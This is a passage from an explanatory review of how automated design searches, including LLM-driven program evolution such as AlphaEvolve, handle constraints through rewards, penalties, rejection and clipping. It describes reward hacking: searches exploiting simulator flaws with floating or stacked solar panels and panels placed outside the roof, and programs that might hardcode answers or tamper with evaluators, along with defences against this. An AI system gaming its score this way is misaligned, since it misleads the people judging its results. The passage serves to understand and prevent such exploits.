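Rollback takes time because the model must stop, wait for the force test and rewrite part of its design. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, trained a model called STABLE to produce sound structures without checks while it works. STABLE receives a list of the grid cells that an object should fill and writes a list of bricks to fill them. Xu and colleagues first trained it on existing brick structures and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several structures for each task and training makes the higher-scoring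 ones more likely.

The score is the sum of four rewards:

| Reward | How it is calculated | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −2 for each cell that more than one brick occupies | −10 to 0 |
| Shape | 5 × the number of cells filled in both the design and the target, divided by the number filled in either | 0 to 5 |
| Interlocking | 3 × the share of bricks above the bottom layer that rest on at least two others | 0 to 3 |
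| Connectivity | 2 × the share of filled cells that belong to the main piece standing on the ground | 0 to 2 |

A structure receives the interlocking and connectivity rewards only if it has no collisions and stays inside the grid. None of the rewards involves calculating forces.

Before reinforcement learning, the model matched the target shapes fairly well, but every structure had overlapping bricks. Afterwards, 99 per cent of structures had no collisions and all stayed inside the grid. Xu and colleagues also ran BrickGPT's force test on the valid structures, and the score of the weakest brick averaged 1.000, the highest possible. STABLE took 58 seconds per structure, compared with 895 for BrickGPT with rejection sampling and rollback. This comparison favours STABLE, because BrickGPT learned to work from written descriptions rather than lists of cells.

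The results for connectivity are less clear. With the connectivity reward, an average of 97 per cent of the filled cells belonged to the main piece, but only 49 per cent of the structures counted as fully connected. When Xu and colleagues trained the model without the reward, these figures were 73 and 45 per cent. The reward therefore removed most of the loose material but only slightly increased the share of structures that had none.

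The relative sizes of the rewards may explain this. If half the structures are fully connected and the overall average is 97 per cent, the other half must have an average of about 6 per cent of their cells in loose pieces. If a loose piece of that size lies within the target shape, deleting it would gain 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 in connectivity reward but lose about 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 in shape reward. Unless the model can attach the piece, leaving it loose therefore scores higher than deleting it.

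Half the structures could be disconnected despite perfect stability scores, possibly because some objects have several parts that stand separately on the baseplate. Two towers side by side can both be stable, but the connectivity reward would count the smaller one as loose. The solar patch would accept both towers because it starts from every triangle on the ground. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference or say whether a structure had to be connected to count as valid for the stability scores.

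Without the connectivity and interlocking rewards, the model filled the target with large numbers of the smallest bricks. This raised the shape match from 0.907 to 0.978, but only 2 per cent of the structures were fully connected.

### How often loose material appears

Topology optimisation provides more evidence on how well connectivity constraints work. Researchers have trained models to imitate its optimised layouts, and some have counted how many of the new layouts contain loose material. Mazé and Ahmed (2022), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, tested their model, TopoDiff, with and without guidance against loose material. TopoDiff starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a layout appears. In the guided version, a classifier estimates the chance that the layout has no loose material at each of the later steps, and the program adjusts the layout slightly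 to increase that chance.

The guidance reduced the share of layouts with floating material by about a sixth, from 6.64 to 5.54 per cent, and by a similar proportion, from 7.53 to 6.21 per cent, on problems with types of support that the model had not trained on. Mazé and Ahmed turned on a second guide at the same time, which favoured stiffer layouts, so part of the improvement may be due to that. The type of model mattered much more than the guidance, since an older model, TopologyGAN, produced floating material in 46.78 per cent of its layouts.

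Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei (2026), in *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization*, had more success by correcting finished layouts. Their check resembles a breadth-first search but produces a penalty that changes smoothly. The smoothness matters because their method improves a layout by calculating how a small change in each cell would affect the penalty. A simple count of loose pieces usually stays the same after a small change, so it doesn't show which changes would help.

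The check starts at the densest cell and repeatedly spreads to the cells above, below and on either side, passing only through material. Each cell gets a value H for how strongly it is connected to the starting cell. If ρ is the density of material in a cell, the penalty is the sum of (ρ − H) × ρ over all cells except the starting one. A cell full of material that the spread never reaches adds 1, while an empty cell adds nothing. Because the check starts from the densest cell rather than a support, it tests whether the layout is in one piece but not whether anything holds it up.

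Lutheran and colleagues applied this correction to 500 layouts from their best model. The number with floating material fell from 33 (6.6 per cent) to 4 (0.8 per cent). However, the number whose stiffness was more than 30 per cent off the reference stayed at 11, so the correction did not repair badly designed layouts.

They also used the same penalty while training the model, but they didn't train a version without it for comparison, so its effect there is unknown. It didn't guarantee connected layouts. After they retrained a model for loads that change over time, 48 per cent of its layouts had floating material.

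| Constraint | Designs with loose material without it | Designs with loose material with it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance during generation, familiar supports (Mazé and Ahmed) | 6.64% | 5.54% |
| Guidance during generation, new supports (Mazé and Ahmed) | 7.53% | 6.21% |
| Correction of finished layouts (Lutheran and colleagues) | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Connectivity reward during training (Xu and colleagues) | 55% | 51% |

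These studies used different tasks and definitions, so the rows are not directly comparable. Still, the largest improvement came from working on the finished design, as the solar patch does. Guidance and training only make loose material less likely, whereas a check on the finished design can find any that remains.

A generated layout can fail even when it has no loose pieces. In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) generated about 1.2 million three-dimensional structures and kept 501,865 of them to train a model. The trained model made one attempt at each of 2,000 new problems, and 42.4 per cent of its designs failed at least one of three tests: whether the forces could be solved, whether the structure was stiff enough and whether it used too much material. The force calculation can fail when a structure cannot stay in equilibrium.

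Most of the loose material in these studies was probably accidental, because the models were imitating connected layouts and made mistakes. The solar search, however, rewarded floating panels because they added to the energy collected. *Topology Optimization with Text-Guided Stylization* (2023) describes a similar incentive in a program that scores a structure on its stiffness and on how well its appearance matches a written description. Floating decorations can improve the appearance score while barely affecting stiffness, so the program needs a separate step to find and delete disconnected pieces.

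Another option is to add gravity to the simulator. *Continuation strategies to mitigate convergence to low-performing local optima in topology optimization* (2025), a study that includes the design of soundproof panels, makes each structure carry its own weight, which should penalise any piece that nothing holds up. A minority of the designs still had disconnected regions. For a simpler beam problem, the researchers solved this by penalising cells that were neither solid nor empty, which suggests that partly filled cells had been holding the pieces together in the simulation. They did not add this step for the panels because it would have taken more computation, and they report that enforcing full connectivity slightly reduces the performance of some of the best designs.

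## Overlap penalties and the price of breaking a rule

With the connectivity check in place, the solar search again found designs with very high scores, made up of slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. Brenner and colleagues attribute the scores to the ray tracer, the part of the simulator that calculates which panels are in shadow. When the gap between two panels was small enough, the ray tracer did not treat the upper one as solid. Sunlight passed through it, and the simulator counted the same light for both panels.

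They blame a floating-point check but don't show its code. One common feature of ray tracers would have this effect. Because of rounding error, a ray that starts on a panel can appear to hit that same panel at a distance of almost zero, so programmers often make the ray tracer ignore any hit closer than some small distance. It then also misses a second panel within that distance. Slivers can also go undetected if they lie between the rays, which start from a limited number of points.

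Stacking five flat panels within the ignored distance would score five times as much as using one, although in reality the top panel would shade the other four. An open cube with the same cell area collects little more than twice as much as one flat panel.

The connectivity check doesn't prevent this and may even help a stack pass. If its rounding cells are larger than the gaps between stacked panels, the panels' corners can count as joined. Brenner and colleagues don't give the cell size, so it is unclear whether this happened.

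### Measuring an overlap

Brenner and colleagues say that they used overlap penalties, but they print no formula or weight. A standard version is

score = E − w · Σ d

where E is the energy collected, d is the penetration depth of a pair of parts, and the sum covers every pair. The penetration depth is the shortest distance that one part would have to move to stop overlapping the other. The weight w sets how much score each unit of depth costs. For two discs with radii r₁ and r₂ whose centres are a distance D apart, d = max(0, r₁ + r₂ − D). For example, discs with radii of 3 and 2 centimetres and centres 4 centimetres apart overlap by 1 centimetre.

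This formula wouldn't stop the solar stacks. The simulated panels have no thickness, so two parallel panels half a millimetre apart do not overlap. The programmer has to require a minimum clearance c and count any shortfall as depth, so that d = max(0, c − gap). If c is 2 millimetres, a gap of half a millimetre counts as a depth of 1.5 millimetres.

The clearance rule conflicts with the connectivity check, which requires panels to touch. Joined panels have a gap of zero, so the rule would penalise every joint in a sound structure. Exempting panels that share an edge would allow the exploit again, because two panels 20 metres long could be joined at an angle of a thousandth of a degree and never be more than 0.35 millimetres apart. Preventing this would require another rule, such as a minimum angle between joined panels. It is unknown how the solar team's penalties treated joints.

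The weight also needs care. Suppose that a flat panel collects 1 unit of energy, the ray tracer misses panels less than 1 millimetre apart, the clearance is 2 millimetres and the weight is 0.8 per millimetre. Adding a second panel above the first then has these effects:

| Gap (mm) | Extra energy in the simulator | Depth (mm) | Penalty | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
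| 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.96 | +0.04 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.79 |

The optimiser could widen the gap to 0.99 millimetres and still gain. If the reviewers had seen only stacks with half-millimetre gaps, they would have wrongly thought that this penalty worked. In this example, a weight of 1 or more prevents the exploit.

If the clearance were 1 millimetre, exactly the distance at which the ray tracer fails, no weight would be enough. A gap of 0.99 millimetres would count as a depth of only 0.01, so stacking would still improve the score at any weight below 100. At a gap of 0.999 millimetres, it would do so at any weight below 1,000. The clearance therefore has to exceed the ray tracer's failure distance by some margin. To choose the clearance, the programmer has to understand the flaw in the ray tracer as well as recognise the designs that exploit it.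 Correcting the shadow test would remove the reward for stacking.

### When breaking the rule pays

The shape of a penalty matters as much as its weight. Suppose a search maximizes a number x subject to the rule x ≤ 1, and the programmer replaces the rule with a penalty that depends on a, the amount by which x exceeds 1. If x does not exceed 1, a is zero.

A quadratic penalty gives the score x − w·a². Programmers often choose it because it changes smoothly, but a very small violation costs almost nothing. With a weight of 10, going from 1 to 1.01 gains 0.01 and costs only 0.001. The score is highest where the next small step gains exactly as much as it costs:

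1 − 2w(x − 1) = 0, so x = 1 + 1/(2w)

A larger weight makes the violation smaller but never removes it.

With a linear penalty, the score is x − w·a, so each unit of excess adds 1 to the score and subtracts w. If w is below 1, the score keeps rising as x increases. If w is above 1, the score is highest at x = 1, and increasing w further doesn't change that optimum.

A bounded penalty, such as a/(1 + a), approaches 1 as the excess grows but never reaches it. An excess of a adds a to the score, and the penalty subtracts a/(1 + a), which is always less. Breaking the rule therefore always raises the score, and the optimiser increases x without limit. If the penalty is multiplied by a weight w above 1, breaking the rule still raises the score once the excess is larger than w − 1. With a weight of 100, an optimiser that takes small steps from x = 1 would stay there, because its first steps would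 lower the score. But one that could jump to x = 101 would gain 100 and lose only about 99 to the penalty.

| Penalty | Best x when w = 0.5 | Best x when w = 2 | Best x when w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, w·a² | 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Linear, w·a | No limit | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded, w·a/(1 + a) | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A linear penalty generally enforces a rule once its weight exceeds the largest possible gain in score per unit of violation. In a design search, nobody knows this maximum in advance, because many exploits produce surprisingly large gains from small violations.

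A fixed penalty, like the one in the connectivity check, has to exceed the whole gain from breaking the rule. If the penalty had equalled the energy of one flat panel, the floating design from the first solar search would still have scored about three, compared with 2.2 for the open cube.

If the score has a known maximum, the programmer can make the penalty for breaking a rule too large for any design to offset. Georgiev and colleagues did this when they used AlphaEvolve to choose as many whole numbers as possible between 1 and N so that multiplying any two of them and adding 1 gives a multiple of some square number larger than 1. The score was the share of the N numbers chosen, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The share can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score obeys the rule.

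A solar collector has a similar maximum. Its panels can't collect more direct light than they would if they all faced the sun, unshaded, all day. A penalty larger than that amount, plus an allowance for reflected light, would outweigh anything a design could gain from shadows the simulator missed, but it wouldn't protect against an error elsewhere in the simulator that inflated the calculated energy.

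### Google's advice on ignored penalties

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists ignored penalties as one of three risks. When the objective is a score minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may achieve a higher objective value by ignoring the constraint. The guide recommends increasing the weight substantially and, if that fails, adding an instruction to the problem description, such as "Solutions violating constraint X are invalid regardless of score."

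Increasing the penalty weight can eliminate the violation if the penalty is linear, but it only shrinks the violation if the penalty is quadratic, and may fail completely if it is bounded. The added instruction goes to the language model that writes the programs and doesn't change the scoring function. If the model breaks the rule anyway, its program can still score highly and become a parent of later programs. To make the instruction true, the user would have to program the evaluator to reject violations.

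The second of the three risks is that AlphaEvolve may concentrate on one part of a combined score and neglect the rest. Google Cloud advises reducing the weight of that part, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. The third risk is that AlphaEvolve may find inputs for which the evaluator returns a falsely high score, including floating-point edge cases. For this, Google Cloud recommends using fixed random seeds and checking the winners on data the search has not used.

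The stacked panels seem to be a floating-point edge case, but neither fixing the random seed nor testing on new data would have caught them. A fixed seed makes an evaluation repeatable, and the ray tracer's error was probably repeatable already. If the new data were sunlight for another day or city, the same stack would still collect too much energy in the simulation.

The guide also lists general precautions:

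- Reject programs that contain commands for reaching outside their own code.
- Confirm that the program hasn't changed any code it was supposed to leave alone.
- Run the program twice on the same input and check that the results match.
- Be suspicious if an evaluation finishes in microseconds, because the program may simply contain the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see.

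These are sensible defences against programs that interfere with their own evaluation, but they don't address physically impossible designs. A program that prints the coordinates of stacked panels is ordinary code and would pass all of them. Hiding the scoring code wouldn't help either, because a search can find the exploit by trial and error from the scores alone. Google Cloud gives no test results for any of this advice.

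### Steering with a penalty and judging by the rule

A search can use a penalty to guide the optimiser and a separate test to decide which designs are acceptable. Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, took this approach to designing gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space. The power of the light must stay within 3.5 megawatts, 2 kilowatts or 10 milliwatts, depending on where it is in the instrument.

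ADAPT tries to minimise a loss, which is the sum of a sensitivity term and a penalty for each limit exceeded. If P is the power at some point and T is the limit there, the excess is a = P/T − 1 and the penalty is a/(1 + a), the bounded form that never holds in the simple example. The sensitivity term is the average base-10 logarithm of the detector's noise relative to a reference detector, so cutting the noise to a tenth lowers the loss by 1. This makes it possible to work out how much improvement would compensate for breaking a limit:

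| Power at one point | Penalty | Cut in noise that would offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over the limit | 0.09 | 19% |
| Twice the limit | 0.5 | 68% |
| Ten times the limit | 0.9 | 87% |
| A thousand times the limit | 0.999 | 90% |

However badly a design breaks one limit, a 90 per cent cut in noise is enough to make up for it.

Feng and colleagues say that the penalty makes gradient-based optimisation easier. The bounded form probably helps because one bad violation can't dominate the loss. ADAPT's lasers can have up to 200 watts of power. If a 200-watt beam reached a point with a 10-milliwatt limit, a linear penalty with a weight of 1 would be 19,999, and differences in sensitivity would hardly affect the total. The bounded penalty would be just under 1. Its disadvantage is that its gradient is weaker for large violations. At ten times the limit, a small reduction in power lowers the penalty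 by only a hundredth as much as it would at the limit.

ADAPT therefore judges feasibility separately. A design is feasible only if the power is within the limit at every constrained point, and only a feasible design can count as the final result. When the system compares possible starting designs, it ranks the feasible ones first, in order of loss. The infeasible ones follow in order of their worst violation, and designs that the simulator can't evaluate come last. For example, a design that obeys every limit and has a loss of 0.3 ranks above one that exceeds a limit by 10 per cent and has a loss of 0.1 with the penalty included.

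ADAPT's average loss was 0.204 on eight detector layouts it had not seen before, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser and 0.540 for the best general-purpose system for evolving programs. These results don't show how much the feasibility rule contributed. Feng and colleagues tested which parts of ADAPT mattered by removing its method of choosing starting designs, its improved optimiser and its scientific guidance in separate tests, but they kept the rule in all three.

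A penalty alone could have given the solar search nearly the same ordering. ERA chooses programs mainly by rank, so a very large penalty weight would put every overlapping design below every one without overlaps, with the worst overlaps last. In a search like ADAPT's, which follows the slope of the loss, such a weight could outweigh every other term in the loss.

### Rejecting designs outright

The simplest policy is to reject every design that breaks a rule, but then the optimiser gets no information that distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless design.

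A geometry problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve shows why this matters. The task was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders, each with a radius of 1, so that every cylinder touches all the others. Two such cylinders touch when the shortest distance between their axes is exactly 2. An obvious score would count the cylinders that touch and reject any arrangement in which they overlap. Georgiev and colleagues instead took the difference between 2 and the actual distance for each pair, squared it and added up the results. The two methods compare as follows for a single pair:

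| Distance between axes | Situation | Counting contacts | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Overlap | Rejected | 0.01 |
| 2.1 | Gap | No contact | 0.01 |
| 2.01 | Smaller gap | No contact | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Touching | One contact | 0 |

When a gap shrinks from 2.1 to 2.01, the count stays the same, but the squared difference falls by a factor of 100. Using the squared difference also lets the search pass through overlapping arrangements on the way to a valid one.

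AlphaEvolve reduced the total for seven cylinders to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, so all 21 distances were within a few trillionths of 2. Mathematicians had already proved that such arrangements exist, using about four months of processor time for one arrangement and a month for another. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's result is accurate enough to be the basis for a proof, though it isn't one itself. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve couldn't get the total below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the maximum. The researchers also report that the distance-based score made the search faster and more successful, but they give no figures for the alternative.

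Georgiev and colleagues still needed a hard limit alongside the softer score, because the search could have exploited numerical inaccuracies by using almost parallel cylinders. They checked that the contacts lay inside a cube with sides of length 100.

Outright rejection does work for some problems. In another AlphaEvolve experiment, the task was to fit a given number of squares into a unit square and make the sum of their side lengths as large as possible. Any overlap gave a score of minus infinity. AlphaEvolve still matched the best known results for seven cases with 10 to 50 squares, but not for some larger numbers.

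Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used rejection to search for Ramanujan graphs. These are networks in which every node has the same number of links and a measure of how evenly the links are spread meets a strict limit. AlphaEvolve gave a score of minus infinity to any network that missed the limit, yet found useful examples with as many as 163 nodes, compared with at most 12 before.

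Rejecting invalid candidates was probably less harmful for the networks than for the cylinders because valid networks are easier to find. Large random networks usually come close to meeting the limit, but seven randomly placed cylinders will almost never all touch.

AlphaEvolve also benefits from what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, in which each program searches for the best design it can find within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The evaluator scores only the best design found, so a program can use its own soft penalties while it searches, as long as it ends with a valid design. The solar programs each returned a single design, so outright rejection would probably have made the solar search harder.

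A scoring function can also reject designs for some violations and only penalise them for others. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The aim is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. They rejected any arrangement with overlapping tiles. For the rest, the score was the number of tiles plus a penalty of 1 for each uncovered square too many or too few in any row or column.

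The penalty is high enough that the most obvious shortcut scores worse than the best valid arrangement. Lower scores are better, and on a 36 by 36 grid, one tile covering everything would score 1 for the tile and 72 for the missing gaps, a total of 73. The best valid arrangement uses 45 tiles and scores 45. AlphaEvolve found optimal arrangements for all the grids whose side length is a perfect square. Credit for near misses is more useful for the row and column requirement than for overlaps, because it is easy to avoid overlaps one tile at a time but much harder to get every row and column right at once.

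### How much a tolerance is worth

Even a hard constraint usually has a tolerance, since computers round most numbers. Vesper's test problem, packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii, shows how to check whether a tolerance affects a result.

AlphaEvolve's result passed a strict check. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used a check from the open-source program OpenEvolve that lets circles overlap each other or extend beyond the square by up to one millionth. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) allowed the same slack in a system that runs on a small open-source language model. That system gives any packing that fails the check a score of −0.1, whether it fails by a little or a lot.

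| Packing | Check | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Strict | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | Slack of 0.000001 | 2.635983099 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run after shrinking the circles | Strict | 2.635982839 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run | Strict | 2.635977709 |
| ThetaEvolve, best with slack | Slack of 0.000001 | 2.6359857 |
| ThetaEvolve, best without slack | Strict | 2.63598308 |

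ShinkaEvolve's main result is about 0.00012 higher than AlphaEvolve's, and the slack in its check can account for at most 0.000026 of that gain. Any packing that passes with the slack will also pass the strict check if every radius shrinks by one millionth, because each circle then moves back from the edge by the full allowance and the gap between any two circles grows by twice the allowance. Shrinking all 26 circles lowers the sum of the radii by 26 × 0.000001 = 0.000026, so at least 0.00009 of the gain is real.

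The actual effect was much smaller. Lange and colleagues had to shrink each radius by only 0.00000001 to pass the strict check, which reduced the sum of the radii by 0.00000026.

The slack matters more in the comparison between ThetaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, because their results are closer. With the slack, ThetaEvolve's best score is ahead by 0.0000026, a tenth of what the slack could add to a score. On the strict check, that lead shrinks by more than 90 per cent, to about 0.00000024.

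Wang and colleagues also report that training the language model during the search raised their best score with slack from 2.6359834 to 2.6359857. This gain is also well below what the slack could add to a score, so the two scores alone don't establish that the trained model found a better packing.

Lange and colleagues argue that searching with a relaxed rule and repairing the result afterwards can be useful. Their separate run with the strict check needed more attempts and ended 0.000005 below the repaired packing. But this compares only two runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

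The same calculation would give a very different result for the solar panels. In the circle problem, a small violation brings a small gain, and shrinking the circles slightly removes the violation while barely lowering the score. With the solar panels, a gap of half a millimetre between two panels can add a whole panel's worth of false energy. Moving them far enough apart for the ray tracer to register the shadow would remove all of that false energy. A small tolerance is therefore safe only if the score can't change much within it.

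A search can use a quick check for most of its work and a more reliable one at the end. Nagda and colleagues did this in another part of their study, where checking a single candidate thoroughly took too long. They had AlphaEvolve write checkers that ran up to 10,000 times faster. Such a program might gain speed by giving wrong answers, so they tested the new checkers on sample problems, had a second language model review them and inspected them by hand. They then ran the slow, exhaustive check on the final candidates, so their results don't depend on the fast checkers being right.

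### Removing overlaps afterwards in chip placement

Chip designers let components overlap during the search and separate them in a later step. A chip can contain millions of small circuit blocks, called cells, which have to sit side by side in rows. Shorter wires generally make a chip faster and reduce its power use, so a placement program is designed to keep connected cells close together. If it didn't account for overlaps, it could put many cells in the same place.

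Many placement programs begin with global placement, which minimises the total wire length plus a weighted penalty for putting too many cells in one region. The program starts with a low weight, so the cells can move past one another, and gradually increases it to spread them out. A second stage, called legalisation, moves each cell to a free position in a row to remove any remaining overlaps. A third stage makes small local improvements, such as swapping neighbouring cells.

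For example, take three cells of width 1 on a single row, each with a wire to the point at position 5. The program minimises the total wire length plus w times the total overlap between pairs:

| Weight | One of the best sets of positions | Wire length | Total overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5, 5 and 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4.5, 5 and 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 4, 5 and 6 | 2 | 0 |

If global placement stops at a weight of 0.8, legalisation moves the outer cells to positions 4 and 6, and the wire length doubles from 1 to 2. A layout can therefore look better before legalisation than it really is, so designers need to compare the legalised versions. Removing most of the overlap beforehand also helps, because on a crowded chip a cell that moves a long way may displace others and lengthen their wires too.

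This approach works because the wire length between two cells is still meaningful when they overlap. In Le Digabel and Wild's terms, the rule against overlap is therefore relaxable during global placement. In the solar simulator the rule is unrelaxable, because panels that are too close together make the shadow calculation wrong. A repair step for the solar search would have to separate the panels before the simulator scored them. Otherwise the search would keep selecting stacked designs for energy they would lose once the panels were separated.

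## Limits on position, size and material

Brenner and colleagues report a third exploit, in which the search moved panels outside the permitted box so that they would not shade one another. They mention it only in their introduction and conclusion, and give neither a picture of such a design nor its score.

A design could collect more energy by extending outside the box. The open cube fits five squares of panel onto a roof with room for one, and it collects 2.2 times as much energy as a flat panel. The same five squares laid flat, side by side, would collect five times as much as that panel. They would all touch the ground and none would overlap, so the design would pass the connectivity check and avoid the overlap penalty.

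Five panels on open ground really would collect that much energy, so this exploit doesn't depend on an error in the physics. The limit on position is therefore relaxable in Le Digabel and Wild's terms, unlike the rules against floating and stacked panels. It is still an exploit, because the aim was to get the most energy from one roof and four of the panels would be on somebody else's property.

The same thing happens in much simpler searches. *Analysis of modular CMA-ES on strict box-constrained problems* (Vermetten, López-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023) studies a popular optimiser that draws candidates from a bell curve and shifts the curve towards the better ones. One of the test problems is a plain slope inside a box, where the best permitted point is a corner. A widely used version of the test also scores points outside the box, and every point past the corner scores better than the best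 permitted one. On that version, the optimiser took larger and larger steps down the slope and soon left the box.

Brenner and colleagues responded by limiting the coordinates. In the prompt, they told the language model to keep x, y and z between 0 and 20 metres, and warned that the evaluator would give any violation a score of zero. Any working panel scores more than zero, so this is a hard constraint. The evaluator needs to check only the corners of each triangle, because a triangle whose corners are all inside a box is entirely inside it. This check would not be enough for an L-shaped roof, where a triangle with a corner in each arm could stick out across the gap.

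The paper states the limits inconsistently. The box is 10 metres high in its mathematical model but 20 metres high in the prompt. The study's baseline, an open cube on a 20-metre base, would fit only the taller box. The model also caps the total panel area at 800 square metres, twice the roof area, whereas the final searches used caps of 3, 5 and 20 times the roof area.

Only the checking code determines which designs count, so the programmer should define each limit once, in that code, and copy the value into the prompt and the paper automatically. If the prompt allows 20 metres but the code allows only 10, the language model will waste attempts on designs that score zero. If the code allows 20 metres but the paper says 10, readers will wrongly believe the designs were limited to 10.

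The limit also needs a small tolerance, because good designs often use the full width of the roof and rounding error could put a corner at 20.000000000000004 metres. An extra thousandth of a millimetre would be safe, since a panel gains almost nothing from it.

### Reject, clip or reparametrise

There are three common ways to keep a coordinate x between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. In the table, S(x) is the simulator's score and u is a number the optimiser can choose freely.

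| Method | Formula | What happens to a proposal of 23 m if the limits are 0 and 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | score = S(x) if a ≤ x ≤ b, otherwise 0 | It scores 0 |
| Clip | new x = min(max(x, a), b) | It becomes 20 m |
| Reparametrise | x = a + (b − a)(sin u + 1)/2 | No value of u produces it |

**Rejection** hides near misses from the optimiser, as with overlaps, and wastes more candidates as designs get more complicated. If each coordinate independently has a 90 per cent chance of being inside the limits, a design with 20 coordinates has a 12 per cent chance of being valid. A design with 20 triangles has 180 coordinates and a chance of about 6 in a billion.

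Vermetten and colleagues found this effect when they gave every point outside the box the same infinitely bad value. With 5 coordinates, their optimiser did only slightly worse than with a method for handling the limits. With 20 coordinates and a random starting point, it did much worse, and in some runs almost every point it tried was outside the box. The solar search was probably affected less, because a language model given the limits can write a program that stays within them.

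**Clipping** makes every proposal valid, but designs pile up on the boundary. Suppose a search proposes wall positions with a mean of 19 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. About 31 per cent of the proposals will exceed a 20-metre limit, and clipping will put all of them at exactly 20 metres.

Clipping could recreate an earlier exploit in the solar collectors. If a program placed two upright panels at x = 21 and x = 22, clipping would move both to x = 20, where they would overlap. The ray tracer might then miss the shadow that one casts on the other, so the overlap check has to come after clipping. Clipping can also change a panel's shape and tilt if only some of its corners are outside the limits.

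In *Differential evolution outside the box*, Kononova, Caraffini and Bäck (2020) describe two alternatives to clipping that avoid the pile-up. If the limits are 0 and 20 metres, mirroring reflects a point back from the limit it crossed, so 23 metres becomes 17. Wrapping treats the two limits as joined, so 23 metres becomes 3. Kononova and colleagues suggest that wrapping may disrupt a search least, because clipping slows the search down and mirroring reverses its direction. But in Vermetten and colleagues' tests, which used a different optimiser, wrapping generally did worse than clipping or mirroring. If the best design is near a limit, wrapping moves a proposal that slightly overshoots that limit to the opposite side of the box. Clipping did better on average than no handling, though not on every problem.

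**Reparametrisation** changes the numbers that the optimiser controls. The sine formula comes from MINUIT, a program for fitting models to data. The sine of u is always between −1 and 1, so x stays within the limits.

The disadvantage is that equal steps in u no longer produce equal steps in x. With limits of 0 and 20 metres, raising u by 0.1 moves x by about a metre if x starts in the middle of the range, but by only 5 centimetres if it starts at the upper limit. MINUIT's *Basic concepts* advises against unnecessary limits because the formula turns "a nice linear problem into a nasty non-linear one". At a limit, the slope with respect to u is zero whatever the slope with respect to x. According to MINUIT's *Getting the Right Minimum with Limits*, a search can therefore get stuck there even if the best value is elsewhere. This affects optimisers that follow the slope, but not ERA, which compares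 finished programs.

### Capping the area and setting a minimum width

The box doesn't limit how much material a design uses. If area is free, a search can often raise its score simply by adding panels. Brenner and colleagues capped the total area because it is closely related to cost. With v₁, v₂ and v₃ as the corners of a triangle, the rule is

Σ ½ |(v₂ − v₁) × (v₃ − v₁)| ≤ A

where A is the cap and the sum covers all the triangles. For half of the 20-metre roof, with corners at (0, 0, 0), (20, 0, 0) and (20, 20, 0), the cross product has a length of 400, so the area is 200 square metres. A cap of three times the roof area allows six such triangles.

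A programmer could instead penalize material use, as in the awning example, which subtracted 0.5 for each square metre of cloth. A penalty lets the search determine how much material is worth using, but only if the programmer knows how many units of energy a square metre should count for. A cap doesn't require that knowledge, and it lets the programmer compare designs that use the same amount of material.

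The cap also limits how much an undetected exploit can raise the score. If the ray tracer missed the shadows in a stack of flat panels, a cap of three times the roof area would limit the stack's score to three times that of a single panel. Without a cap, the search could keep raising the score by adding panels.

But an area cap doesn't stop slivers, which use hardly any material. A minimum width for each panel would exclude them more reliably than a minimum area, because a long sliver can have enough area to pass. A triangle's smallest width is twice its area divided by its longest side. A sliver 20 metres long with an area of 0.005 square metres is half a millimetre wide, so a minimum width of 5 millimetres would exclude it. Brenner and colleagues do not report using such a rule.

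### Wind farms with irregular boundaries

Wind farms have more complicated limits on position. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower wind, which reduces the output of other turbines in the wake. An optimiser can therefore increase output by spreading the turbines out, and will place them outside the site if nothing prevents it.

In *A comparison of eight optimization methods*, Thomas, Baker and colleagues (2023) had specialists apply eight methods to the same problem, based on two Dutch offshore wind farms. The specialists had to place 81 turbines, each with a rotor 198 metres across, in five separate regions. Turbines had to be at least two rotor diameters (396 metres) apart, and none could stand between the regions.

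In an unoptimised example layout that came with the problem, wakes reduced energy output by 17.28 per cent compared with what the turbines would have produced in undisturbed wind. The best layouts from the eight methods lost between 15.49 and 15.69 per cent, so their annual output was 1.9 to 2.2 per cent higher than the example's. The best and worst of these results differed in output by less than 0.3 per cent. Thomas and colleagues caution that their wake model is too simple to establish which layout would be best in practice.

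The methods handled the boundary in different ways. One began with the turbines packed together in the middle of the site and let them spread past its edges, then gradually increased the penalties until the turbines moved back inside. Three chose from lists of permitted positions, which is a form of reparametrisation because the lists exclude forbidden positions. Two of those three produced the best and second-best layouts, but the methods differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the lists.

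All eight layouts had many turbines close together along the outer edge. Turbines there get undisturbed wind from outside the farm, so the crowding is not a side effect of clipping. One team used clipping to create this crowding, by generating a starting grid on an enlarged site and moving the turbines that fell outside the real site to the nearest points on its boundary.

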